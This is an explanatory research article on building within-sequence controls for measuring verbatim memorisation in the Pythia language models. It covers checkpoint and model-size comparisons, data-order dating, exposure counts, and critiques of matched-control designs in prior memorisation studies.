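# Within-sequence controls for memorisation, built from Pythia checkpoints and model sizes

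## Memorisation, the Pythia models and the two kinds of comparison

A language model has memorised a piece of its training text when it can reproduce that piece word for word. This matters to developers because the text may be private or under copyright. Researchers want to know how a model memorises a particular passage and which parts of the model are involved in reproducing it. To study this, most compare the passage with a different text that the model did not memorise. A within-sequence control instead uses the same text, measured in a model that has not memorised it.

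Suppose that a passage of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) appears in the data for training step 60,300 of Pythia-6.9B. The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia models with their training data and with saved copies of each model, called checkpoints. One checkpoint dates from step 60,000 and the next from step 61,000. Given the first half of the passage, the earlier checkpoint produces a fluent but different second half, and the later one produces the true second half. The wording, length and subject of the passage are the same in both measurements, so the difference must lie in the model. The comparison is meant to show whether training on this passage caused the change and where in the network the change happened. The design has no founding paper and combines separate work on memorisation, causal estimation and the internal workings of networks.

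### Likelihood, greedy decoding and the memorisation score

At every position in a text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next yields the log-likelihood of the text:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. The sum is at most zero, and it rises as the model predicts the text better.

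Making the model write, rather than grade, a text requires a rule for choosing tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, adds it to the prompt and repeats. Chance plays no part, so one prompt has one continuation. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, built the standard test for Pythia on this rule. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and compared the next 32 tokens of greedy output with the true ones. A sequence is memorised, or 32-extractable, if all 32 match. The memorisation score is the share that match:

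$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} \mathbf{1}\left(S_{32+i} = G_{32+i}\right)$$

$S$ is the training sequence, $G$ is the greedy output, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 where the two tokens agree and 0 elsewhere.

One of their illustrations uses ten tokens instead of 32. The true text is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States" and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom". Counting the full stop, seven of the ten tokens match, so the score is 0.7. The score compares tokens position by position, so near copies can score low. In another illustration, the model gets three tokens right, then writes "Are they really on trial" where the text has "They are on trial". None of the later tokens match the text in the same position, so the score is 0.3.

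A model that gets 31 of 32 tokens right therefore counts as not having memorised the sequence. This is a problem for a control, because the model still reproduces nearly all of the text. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) reserve "unmemorised" for a score of 0. They also found that scores cluster at the low end, with a sharp spike at 1, so a strict requirement on the control should not exclude many pairs.

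A careful study records both the score and the log-likelihood, because they can disagree. If the probability of the right token rises from 0.02 to 0.30 while a rival token stays at 0.35, the log-likelihood improves by 2.7 but the greedy output does not change. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) found this on a larger scale in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. In Pythia-410M, average token accuracy mostly failed to show the immediate effect of training on a text, while log-likelihood showed it.

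### Why a memorised text needs a control

Reciting a text does not prove that a model trained on it, because some continuations are easy to guess. A model might complete a numbered list, a software licence or boilerplate code without having trained on that copy. Lesci and colleagues point out that treating extractability as an effect of training assumes the model would have failed to produce the text if it had not trained on it. They think this assumption is reasonable for long, complex strings and doubtful for short or simple ones.

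Studies of the network's internals face the same difficulty. An attention head (one of the components that carry information between positions) may be active during recitation but just as active on any source code. Chen and colleagues classed about three quarters of the memorised sequences from three Pythia sizes as structural text, such as code and mathematical expressions, and between 5.5% and 8.6% as free prose. Comparing memorised sequences with randomly drawn ones would therefore largely compare code with prose.

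Studies therefore use a matched control, which is a different, non-memorised text chosen to resemble the memorised one in length, domain, token rarity and duplication count (the number of times the text occurs in the training corpus). *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), a recent example on Pythia, divides memorised sequences into recited ones, whose 32-token continuation occurs more than five times in the corpus, and recollected ones, whose continuation occurs five times or fewer. It compares these with two classes of non-extractable text, using 32 examples in every class. A filter excludes texts with many capitals, code characters, digits or repeated substrings. This removes the crudest mismatches, although all the controls come from the end of the shuffled corpus.

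### What Pythia provides

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes: 70M, 160M, 410M, 1.0B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile after near-deduplication, which removes documents that closely resemble others. Shorter passages must still recur in the deduplicated version, because *Don't Forget!* found recited sequences there.

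Every model was trained for 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. That is 2,097,152 tokens per step and about 146 million sequences in total. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network at step 0, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one after every thousand steps. All model sizes in a suite were trained on the same data in the same order.

The published data loader makes it possible to run experiments with these checkpoints. EleutherAI provides the tokenised, shuffled files and a script, `batch_viewer.py`, that shows chosen portions of the training data as the models received them. A researcher can look up the step at which a passage appeared and pick a checkpoint from before or after it. Two details of the format can cause mistakes. The stored sequences have 2,049 tokens, because each of the 2,048 predictions is compared with the token that follows.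 They also run documents together with no marker in between, so a sequence can start in the middle of a sentence. The memorisation test covers only the first 64 tokens of each sequence, wherever they fall in a document.

The choice of release also matters. In the preliminary version, "v0", three model sizes used batches of 4 million tokens, so the same step number could correspond to different amounts of data in different models. The current version fixed this in 2023.

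Lesci and colleagues excluded the 2.8B size after finding a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the data order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) then tested released models for statistical traces of candidate training orders. The model published as pythia-2.8b-deduped showed no sign of the deduplicated order (p = 0.91) but very strong evidence of the standard one (p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰). A retraining experiment, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, also suggests that this model was trained on the standard Pile. Runs on the standard Pile were consistently closer to the published weights than runs on the deduplicated Pile, while a 70M control model showed the reverse. Its author calls this evidence convincing but not conclusive. The experiment also uncovered corrupt files for the standard 2.8B model, some with identical weights at every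 checkpoint, so a comparison across those checkpoints would find no change. EleutherAI has been repairing the files, but a study using this size would first need to confirm that the weights differ between checkpoints.

### One pass, or one and a half

The standard Pile contains 334 billion tokens and each model trained on about 300 billion, so the standard models completed roughly 0.9 of a pass through the data. They therefore trained on each stored sequence at most once, though a passage could recur if the corpus contained other copies of it.

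The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so its models were trained on the whole corpus once and on part of it again. This is usually described as 1.5 passes, but *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) puts it at 1.45. The paper warns that the deduplicated suite brings back some of the repetition that deduplication removed, so comparing the two suites does not cleanly separate repeated from unrepeated data. Lesci and colleagues note that the second pass contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences, because the cuts between sequences can fall in different places. A passage may therefore return with different text in front of it.

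A study of texts with a single exposure (one occurrence in a training batch) cannot go past the end of the first pass, and published estimates of that point differ. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues place it at 207 billion tokens, which is step 98,705 at 2,097,152 tokens per step (own calculation). *CheckMIABench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in the training data, uses about 98,500, and *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) uses the checkpoint at step 99,000 as the nearest match. Lesci and colleagues stop at 95,000 and assign the remaining 48,000 steps to the second pass.

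The later figures assume that one pass covered all 207 billion tokens. But the training configuration in the Pythia paper lists a data split of 969, 30 and 1, which in this software means parts per thousand for training, validation and testing. If the loader applied that split to the deduplicated Pile, one pass covered about 200.6 billion tokens and ended near step 95,650 (own calculation). The last regular checkpoint before that is step 95,000, where Lesci and colleagues stop.

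So the documented boundary is step 98,700, but step 95,000 is the safe one because it falls inside the first pass on either reading. *CheckMIABench* draws its unseen texts from steps 97,000 to 98,500, and if the split did apply, the model had already been trained on those documents. Printing the loader's batches from step 95,000 onwards would settle the matter by showing the point after which nearly every document has occurred before. Until someone publishes that check, single-exposure studies on the deduplicated models should use no checkpoint later than 95,000.

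### The same text across checkpoints

The first comparison holds the model's size fixed and varies the training step. For the passage at step 60,300, the checkpoint at 60,000 is the within-sequence control and the checkpoint at 61,000 is the candidate for having memorised it. Architecture, starting weights and most of the training history are common to both. What separates them is a thousand steps of training, or 1,024,000 sequences, of which the passage is one. The rest also improved the model, and some of that improvement would have helped with the passage anyway. This is general learning: improvement in predicting a text that would have happened without training on it. The quantity of interest is counterfactual memorisation, which Lesci and colleagues define as

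$$\tau_{x,c} = Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; \infty)$$

$Y_c$ is the model's performance on text $x$ at checkpoint $c$. The first term is the performance of a model that trained on the text at step $g$, and the second is the performance of the same model if it had never trained on the text. The second term can't be observed, so the checkpoint at step 60,000 is used as an approximation, which gets worse the further apart the two checkpoints are.

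### The same text across model sizes

One can also hold the step fixed and vary the model size. Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B trained on the same sequences in the same order, so at any given step they have had the same exposures to a passage. If the larger model recites it and the smaller one does not, the text is a discordant pair. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* reports that Pythia-12B memorised 1.62% of sequences, which would be about 2.4 million of the 146 million. Of the sequences that the 12B model memorised, the 70M model had memorised 19.7%, the 1.4B model 55.4% and the 6.9B model 79.5%. Even the 6.9B and 12B models, the closest pair in size, should therefore yield nearly half a million discordant texts (own calculation). There are also discordant texts in the other direction, as the 12B model did not memorise 11.6% of the sequences that the 6.9B model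 did. General learning is at least as large a problem here as between checkpoints, because a larger model predicts almost everything better. The sizes also differ in learning rate and shape.

### Newer model families

As of late 2026, a few other model families can support at least part of the design. The strongest candidate is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. *CheckMIABench* already uses OLMo 7B in the required way, with a checkpoint at step 400,000 and texts from before and after it. That model's first pass over its 2-trillion-token corpus ended at step 452,000, and the remaining quarter pass used a fresh shuffle. Chen and colleagues applied the 32-token test to OLMo 1, 2 and 3 and to two other families with public data, OpenLLaMA and StarCoder. OpenLLaMA and StarCoder were released without intermediate checkpoints, so they allow only the comparison across sizes. Memorisation rates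 differed by up to a hundredfold between families, with StarCoder near 10% and OLMo 1 lowest, so a search for pairs in OLMo has to cover far more text.

*K2-Horizon* (November 2026) describes four models trained on one corpus of 22 trillion tokens, with checkpoints every 250 steps, compared with every 1,000 in Pythia. But each step of the flagship model covers about 34 million tokens, so its neighbouring checkpoints are about 8.4 billion tokens apart, compared with 2.1 billion in Pythia (own calculation). The flagship's training also had two phases with different data and separate step counters, and the run sometimes rewound to an earlier point. Anyone pairing its checkpoints would have to work out which batches belong to the path that led to the final model.

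## What is gained by comparing a text with itself instead of with a matched text

A matched control and a within-sequence control remove different unwanted influences from a measurement. Splitting the log-likelihood that checkpoint $c$ gives to text $x$ into four parts makes this visible (own decomposition):

$$Y_c(x) = D(x) + G_c + K_c(x) + M_c(x)$$

$D(x)$ reflects the text's difficulty, which stays the same throughout training. Easier texts have higher values, so $D(x)$ is high for a list of consecutive numbers and low for a string of random characters. $G_c$ is general learning that helps every text equally. $K_c(x)$ is learning specific to that kind of text, such as the improvement on a new court opinion from training on other court opinions. Strictly, this is general learning too, because it would have happened without training on the text itself. It has a separate term because only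 a control text of the same kind removes it.

$M_c(x)$ is counterfactual memorisation, because the first three terms add up to the log-likelihood the model would give the text if it had not trained on it. The sum is only approximate for real models, since training helps some texts earlier than others, but it is accurate enough for keeping track of the terms.

### What each subtraction removes

A matched comparison measures the text $x$ and a control text $z$ at the same checkpoint:

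$$Y_c(x) - Y_c(z) = [D(x) - D(z)] + [K_c(x) - K_c(z)] + [M_c(x) - M_c(z)]$$

Comparing a text with a matched text cancels the general learning they share, and also cancels learning about that kind of text if both are of the same kind. Any difference in difficulty between the two texts remains. If the model has partly memorised the matched text, the comparison also understates the effect of memorisation.

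A within-sequence comparison measures $x$ at checkpoint $a$, before the model trained on it, and at a later checkpoint $b$:

$$Y_b(x) - Y_a(x) = [G_b - G_a] + [K_b(x) - K_a(x)] + [M_b(x) - M_a(x)]$$

When a text is compared with itself at two checkpoints, its difficulty cancels exactly, so the researcher does not need to know which properties make a text easy. The difference still includes both memorisation and general learning. Comparing a small and a large model instead gives the same result, with a larger gap in general learning.

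The difference-in-differences estimator combines the two designs by subtracting the control text's change between checkpoints from the target text's change. This removes the effects of difficulty and shared learning. It also removes the effect of learning specific to that kind of text, to the extent that the two texts match.

In an invented example, the model trains on a passage from a court opinion between steps 10,000 and 20,000. The control is another court opinion that the model never trains on. The values are log-likelihoods for 32 tokens, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

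| | Passage, step 10,000 | Passage, step 20,000 | Control, step 10,000 | Control, step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | −90 | −90 | −108 | −108 |
| Shared general learning | +20 | +26 | +20 | +26 |
| Learning about court opinions | +5 | +9 | +5 | +9 |
| Memorisation | 0 | +50 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-likelihood | −65 | −5 | −83 | −73 |

A researcher can observe only the bottom row. The matched comparison at step 20,000 gives −5 − (−73) = 68, which overstates memorisation by 18 nats because the texts differ in difficulty. The within-sequence comparison gives −5 − (−65) = 60, which overstates it by 10 nats because it includes learning. The combination gives 60 − 10 = 50, the true value. If the control were a news article, and learning about news rose only from 5 to 6, the combination would give 53.

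The within-sequence error shrinks as the checkpoints move closer together. No choice of checkpoint shrinks the difference in difficulty.

### Why the difference in difficulty does not average out

With enough texts, differences in difficulty cancel when chance decides which texts go into training. Lesci and colleagues prove that, under random assignment, the plain gap between trained and held-out texts at one checkpoint is an unbiased estimate of average memorisation. They add that this condition can fail in practice, for example when developers deduplicate the training data but not the validation data.

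Studies of recitation sort texts by whether the model recites them, so the memorised group will contain more easy texts than the control group, and a larger sample will not correct this imbalance (own inference).

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia's memorised sequences with a random 3% of the Pile. The clearest differences were in duplication and in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The paper also introduced three categories of memorised sequence: recited, recollected and reconstructed, the last for texts that follow a simple repeating or counting pattern. In models fitted to predict which sequences Pythia would memorise, predictable continuations raised the odds in every category. Unpredictable prompts also raised the odds, except for reconstruction. The paper's explanation is that an unusual prompt often precedes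 only one continuation and so works as an index to it.

Texts matched on length, domain, token rarity and duplication count can still differ in both of these properties. Matching on the final model's perplexity would not help, because memorisation lowers perplexity, and the procedure would favour controls that the model had partly memorised. Matching on perplexity from before the model trained on either text avoids this problem. But a researcher who measures it already has one of the two measurements needed for a within-sequence comparison (own inference).

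Sorting texts by outcome can also be enough to create an apparent difference between the groups. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) divided about 10,000 Pythia sequences into memorised and non-memorised ones, using an overlap score of 0.5 with the true continuation as the threshold. When they disturbed the prompts, the scores of memorised texts fell by 0.6 and those of the others by 0.01, which they interpret as greater fragility of the memorised texts. But no text in the second group had a starting score above 0.5, so none could fall by 0.6 (own inference). Overlap scores from an earlier checkpoint would be limited in the same way, which is a reason to use log-likelihood whether a text is compared with itself or with a matched text.

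### A test case: four groups of 32 sequences

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* is a useful test of matching because its controls are more careful than most. It compares recited and recollected sequences with two control groups, one of rare sequences and one of sequences that the main text describes as duplicated. In Pythia-1B, the loss (negative log-likelihood) of the recited sequences separates from that of the controls by step 256, and the loss of the recollected sequences does so by step 1,000. The paper concludes that much memorisation happens very early, before the model has acquired basic grammar.

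For that to be true, the model must already have trained on the sequences. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, put the deduplicated Pile at about 98 million sequences. (At 1,024 per step, one pass then ends near step 95,700, which agrees with the earlier of the two estimates given above.) If a text has $n$ copies at random places in the pass, the chance that at least one falls within the first $s$ steps is

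$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1024\,s}{98{,}000{,}000}\right)^n$$

| Copies in the corpus | Exposed by step 256 | Exposed by step 1,000 | Exposed by step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 5.1% | 42% |
| 100 | 23% | 65% | almost all |
| 1,000 | 93% | almost all | almost all |

These calculations are my own. Recollected sequences have at most five copies, so by step 1,000 the model had trained on one or two of the 32, and probably fewer. If memorisation explained the gap, those one or two would have to account for all of it. For a gap of 0.2 nats per token in the group's average (an invented figure), each would have to improve by about 4 nats per token. The gap at step 1,000 must therefore come mostly from the texts themselves, which were easier or of a kind that the model learned sooner.

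Whether memorisation could explain an early gap for recited sequences depends on how often they occur. Among texts with 1,000 copies, 93% had at least one exposure by step 256, so it could explain the gap for them. But the prose examples of recitation that Prashanth and colleagues print have between 7 and 175 copies, and at those counts the share is 2% to 37%. Part of the recited gap may also come from the texts themselves.

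The paper's linear classifiers support this reading. They classify the 64 memorised sequences and 64 controls using measurements at a single checkpoint. Up to step 256, they are correct 67% to 69% of the time, and classifiers using loss alone do about as well as those using the paper's gradient-based features. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 4 points for 128 sequences (own calculation). In the first few dozen steps, the model had trained on very few of these texts, so the classifiers must have been using differences between the texts themselves.

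The groups also differ in when the model trained on them. The memorised sequences come from all parts of training, while the controls come from the tail of the corpus, which the paper describes as unseen by every checkpoint but the last. Halfway through the first pass, the model has trained on about half of the single-copy memorised sequences and none of the rare controls. The comparison is then between texts before and after the model trains on them, rather than between texts it memorised and texts it trained on without memorising.

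Documents called "unseen" may not be unseen at late checkpoints, because training included a second, partial pass over the corpus. Documents at the end of the run had already appeared in the first pass, and documents at the end of the corpus appeared before step 100,000 (own inference).

The labels have two smaller problems. The main text says that the duplicated controls occur more than five times, but the appendix says five times or fewer, the same definition it gives for the rare controls. This is probably a slip, since two groups with the same definition would serve no purpose. If the appendix is right, the study has no duplicated control and compares recited sequences only with rare ones. The second problem is that about 10% to 20% of the sequences sampled from the published list of memorised texts failed the 32-token test when the researchers repeated it, probably because of small numerical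 differences between machines. In a within-sequence study, the researcher has to run the test at both checkpoints anyway and can do so on one machine.

### The reply from near-copies

A good objection to the exposure calculation is that the duplication count covers only exact copies of the 32-token continuation. The model may have trained on slightly different versions, in which case the early gap would be a result of memorisation after all.

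Exact matching is a strict way to define whether a text is in the training data, and there are looser ones. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) defines membership by shared runs of $n$ tokens. Setting $n$ to the full length of the text requires an exact copy, while smaller values also capture partial overlap. Many texts that are rare under exact matching would be common under a looser definition.

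Experiments show that near-copies of a sequence add to its memorisation. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial 100-token sequences into books, ten times each, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They then measured how well the model's loss distinguished inserted sequences from new ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies gave 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. When the copies differed from the original in four tokens, the result was 0.87, and with 32 tokens changed it was 0.68. They also searched the Pile and found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences had at least one near-copy with up to four tokens changed. About 10% had as many near-copies as exact ones.

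These numbers are too small to sustain the early-memorisation reading for most texts. Going from five copies to ten raises the share of texts seen at least once by step 1,000 from 5% to 10%. For half of the recollected texts to have been seen by then, each would need about 66 copies or near-copies (own calculation). The survey also covered only sequences that had exact duplicates, and the deduplicated Pile should contain fewer near-copies than the standard one.

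Prashanth and colleagues also offer evidence against the reply. They found that, for rare sequences, the number of close textual matches in the corpus had a neutral or negative relation to memorisation. However, they selected those matches by similarity of meaning over the whole sequence and of spelling in the prompt. A match with the same prompt would make recitation harder if its continuation differed and easier if its continuation was the same. These effects could cancel out and produce a neutral result (own inference).

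Some texts could plausibly reach 66 versions. The recollected prose that Prashanth and colleagues print includes a passage from the Gospels and a standard phrase from American case law, both of which exist in many slightly different forms. With such texts it is hard to distinguish memorisation from learning about a kind of text, because a tenth version of a Bible verse is nearly a copy of the others, while a tenth contract with the same clauses is a new example of a contract.

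### Recitation without a matching exposure

Huang and colleagues examined this problem by hand. Of a million 128-token stretches of training text, they found about 9,000 containing a passage that Pythia-6.9B had memorised, and they sampled 2,500 of these. They estimated that 94% of the memorised passages occurred at least once in every 5 million training sequences, or about 20 times per pass. The remaining 6%, about 150 passages (own calculation), appeared to have been memorised after very few exposures. They sorted these 150 into four types. The last column below shows which part of the sum above each type belongs to (own assignment).

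| Type | Share | Example | Where its predictability comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Java methods whose variable names are in the prompt | Learning about the kind of text |
| Variation | 21% | A psalm with unusual verse numbering | Memorisation from copies that the count missed |
| Induction | 17% | Numbered rows, or a series of font file names | Low difficulty and general learning |
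| Composition | 8% | Liver enzymes with their abbreviations spelled out | Learning about the kind of text |

Huang and colleagues then used a within-sequence control. They gave some of these prompts to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the passage, and it already produced the passage or a close variant. Training on the sequence therefore cannot explain the recitation of those passages. They conclude that memorisation after a single exposure is probably an illusion. Their table gives the share of each type but not the share that the earlier checkpoint could reproduce, so it remains unknown how common the illusion is.

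On these figures, about a fifth of the cases support the reply from near-copies. The proportion is probably higher among the recollected sequences in *Don't Forget!*, because its text filter removes most templates and inductive patterns. If it removed all of them, variations would make up 21 of the remaining 29 percentage points (own calculation). Near-copies could then explain more of the early gap in the recollected group than the exact counts suggest, but the classifiers' success in the first steps would still need another explanation.

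A within-sequence comparison does not require settling this dispute. If a text was already predictable before the model was trained on it, the earlier checkpoint's log-likelihood includes that advantage, whether it came from the text's structure or from near-copies. Subtracting the earlier log-likelihood from the later one removes the advantage and leaves the change between the two checkpoints.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test for generic text that needs only one model. They count a continuation $s$ of a prompt $p$ as memorised only if it is likely after its own prompt and much less likely after other prompts:

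$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

They estimate $P(s)$ by averaging the continuation's probability over prompts drawn at random from the training data. The researcher sets the thresholds $m$ and $n$. In the largest LLaMA and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the usual definition counts as memorised failed this test. Across 50 passages in a small model, the ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation, which they measured by retraining the model without each passage.

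This test finds continuations that are common after any prompt, such as stock phrases, but it should miss those that follow only from their own prompt. After "181 182 183" the model easily continues the count, but it would rarely write the same numbers after a random prompt, so the ratio is high and the test wrongly counts the sequence as memorised (own inference). Many of the templates and inductive patterns that Huang and colleagues found are like this. Comparison with a checkpoint from before the model saw the sequence would reveal them.

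Research on attention also suggests that rare recited texts are often guesses. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained small image-recognition networks to classify sequences from Pythia's attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Using the categories of Prashanth and colleagues, the networks did worst on recollected sequences, with an F1 score (which combines precision and completeness) of 64.7%. They scored at least 89.0% in every class with a simpler scheme of guessed, recalled and non-memorised sequences. Dentan and colleagues conclude that the attention layers have no separate mechanism for memorising text after a few exposures.

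But this also compares different texts. Attention weights reflect a text's layout, and repeated phrases appear in them as diagonal lines. Since Dentan and colleagues define guessed sequences largely by the overlap between prompt and continuation, their networks may be detecting the type of text rather than how the model recites it. Comparing the attention weights with those for the same sequences at an earlier checkpoint could separate the two (own inference).

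### Where a matched text is the better control

A matched comparison measures both texts in one model at one checkpoint, so there is no general learning between the measurements to estimate. This is particularly useful for studying the network's internals, because a given attention head is the same component with the same weights for both texts. Training changes those weights between checkpoints, mostly for reasons unrelated to the passage, and a head in one model size may have no counterpart in another.

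Matching also works for the many models whose developers released only the final weights. It lets a researcher compare one memorised text with dozens of controls and see how much ordinary texts vary, whereas a within-sequence comparison has a single baseline for each text.

A matched text has its largest advantage when the text being studied has many copies. Prashanth and colleagues report that recited sequences, which have many copies, make up about 84% of what Pythia-12B memorised. If six copies are spread at random over the first pass, the first arrives on average one seventh of the way through, near step 13,700. With 1,000 copies, it arrives on average before step 100 (own calculations). Any checkpoint from before step 100 is a network that can barely predict English and differs from the final model in almost every way. For a text with that many copies, an equally common text that the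 final model cannot recite is the more informative control.

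## Dating when a sequence was seen and when it became memorised

To build a within-sequence pair, a researcher needs to know when the model trained on the text and when it began to reproduce it. The published data order shows when the model trained on the text, and testing at many checkpoints shows when reproduction began. For most memorised texts, neither happens at a single step.

### From a position in the data to a training step

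Dating when a sequence was seen starts with EleutherAI's training files, which store the data in training order. The files for the deduplicated Pile come in 83 parts, which a script joins into one. EleutherAI warns that joining them takes more than a day. It still recommends downloading them over tokenising the Pile again, because the download preserves the order. The standard Pile is also available in training order, as *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled*.

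For the deduplicated models, it is easier to use a table of the same data that Lesci, first author of the study by Lesci and colleagues, provides on Hugging Face under the account pietrolesci. Each row has a running number, a batch number and the 2,049 tokens of one sequence. The table comes in 143 chunks of 1,024,000 rows, so each chunk holds exactly what the model trained on between one regular checkpoint and the next. The account also has a plain-text version, which is easier to search. EleutherAI confirmed on GitHub that the tokenised files do not record which part of the Pile a sequence came from, so anyone who wants to compare sequences within one part, such as court opinions, must classify the texts again.

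With 1,024 sequences per batch, a sequence's index $i$ converts directly into a step:

$$\text{batch} = \left\lfloor \frac{i}{1024} \right\rfloor, \qquad \text{last checkpoint before} = 1000 \left\lfloor \frac{i}{1{,}024{,}000} \right\rfloor$$

The sequence at index 30,000,000 is in batch 29,296, counting from zero, because 30,000,000 divided by 1,024 is 29,296.9. Checkpoint 29,000 is the last one before the exposure, and checkpoint 30,000 is the first one after it. Because the count starts at zero, the checkpoint at step 29,000 has trained on batches 0 to 28,999 but not on batch 29,000.

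The conversion is wrong if the training software shuffled the files again when it loaded them. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* tested this by retraining the 70M model for 128 steps with and without the extra shuffle. The retrained weights were almost equally close to the released ones in both cases (cosine similarity 0.999869 with the shuffle and 0.999866 without), so this experiment doesn't show which order was used.

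A better check relies on models assigning slightly higher likelihood to text they trained on recently. If the rebuilt order is right, log-likelihood should rise with a text's position in that order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* found this trend for Pythia-6.9B-deduped on its own data order, and almost no trend for the standard 6.9B model on the same order. The correlations were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. Subtracting an independent model's log-likelihood for the same text cut the number needed by a factor of about ten.

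A local version of this check would suit dating better (own suggestion). At checkpoint 30,000, sequences from the thousand batches just before it should have a higher average log-likelihood than those from the thousand batches just after it. If they do not, the conversion from index to step is unreliable for that model.

### Finding the other copies

A sequence's index shows only when the model trained on that sequence. The model may have trained on the same words many times before and after, in other sequences.

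Two public tools help find copies in the Pile. Infini-gram searches for exact strings, and Data Portraits checks whether 50-character stretches of a text occur in it. Huang and colleagues used both to make sure their test texts were new to the models. Data Portraits never misses an overlap but sometimes reports a false one, so they confirmed its hits with infini-gram.

Dating also requires knowing which batch contains each copy. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* describes an index that links every string of eight tokens to the batches that contain it. The index covers data from the first 100,000 batches and takes up 1.4 terabytes. It can also find near-copies, because a copy that differs from a 32-token continuation in up to three tokens still shares at least one run of eight tokens with it (own calculation). For a few thousand selected texts, it would be simpler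 to scan the 143 chunks once and record every match.

Sampling the data takes even less work, but it cannot reliably date a rare text. Huang and colleagues estimated frequencies by counting 16-token strings in about 10 million of the 98 million sequences. A sample of that size would miss all five copies of a text 58% of the time (own calculation).

In their counts for the 6.9B model, the median memorised passage occurred about nine times per million sequences. That is roughly 880 occurrences in one pass, or nine between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints (own calculation). Some of these occurrences share only 16 tokens with the passage, but it still makes little sense to assign such a text a single "exposure step", so a date of exposure is informative only for texts with few copies.

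### Scoring every checkpoint

Running the whole corpus through a model takes about a third as much computation as training the model. This is why *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* tested only the first 64 tokens of each sequence and, in most experiments, only seven checkpoints.

A study of selected texts can test them at every checkpoint. Testing 10,000 texts at 154 checkpoints requires processing about 99 million tokens, as many as in 47 training batches (own calculation). Storage is the greater burden for the largest model, since each 12B checkpoint takes about 24 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and all 154 take about 3.7 terabytes. EleutherAI provides the original evaluation script, which lets the user choose the model and checkpoint but needs editing to run without a computing cluster and Amazon storage.

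The exact-match test can be run without generating text. In greedy decoding the model predicts each token from its own earlier output, which is identical to the true text as long as every token so far has been right. A sequence is therefore memorised if and only if the model, given the true text throughout, ranks the right token first at all 32 positions (own inference). One pass over the 64 tokens yields this label, the log-likelihood, and the share of positions where the right token ranks first, called top-token accuracy below. Top-token accuracy differs from the memorisation score, which requires the model to generate text and continue from its own mistakes.

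Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, used a binary search to find when a text became extractable. This is efficient if the text becomes extractable once and stays that way. If the model recites a text, stops, and later recites it again, the search finds one of the changes but not necessarily the first, so scoring every checkpoint is safer.

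### Four kinds of trajectory

Once a text has exposure dates and a score at each checkpoint, it can be sorted into one of four groups.

| Trajectory | Pattern | What to do with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible before exposure | The model recites it before the first known copy | Search for missed copies; otherwise exclude it |
| Memorised soon after exposure | Recitation begins at the first checkpoint after a copy | Use the checkpoints on either side as a pair |
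| Memorised much later | Recitation begins in an interval with no known copy | Search that interval for overlapping text |
| Memorised and then lost | The model recites it and later stops | Use the later checkpoint as the control |

Huang and colleagues found texts of the first kind among passages that seemed to have been memorised after one or two exposures. The second kind is meaningful only for rare texts, because a passage with nine exposures in every interval will always seem to have been memorised soon after one of them.

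Borkar and colleagues studied the third kind, which they call assisted memorisation. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL on encyclopaedia text containing email addresses that they had inserted exactly once each. In some settings, up to a third of the memorised addresses could not be extracted at the first checkpoint after exposure, but could be at a later one. To test whether this was just a delay, they took four such addresses and repeated the training between exposure and extraction seven times for each, using fresh data. The addresses became extractable in only about 36% of the trials, so the later training data affected whether they could be extracted.

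They then retrained the models without the texts that overlapped with the late addresses, such as those containing the same first name. All but 10 of 177 addresses were no longer extractable. Fine-tuning on email addresses is very different from pretraining on prose, and a shared first name can make up much of a short address. Still, the result means that an interval without a copy of the text may contain other texts that helped the model recite it, and a search for eight-token strings would miss overlaps as short as a name.

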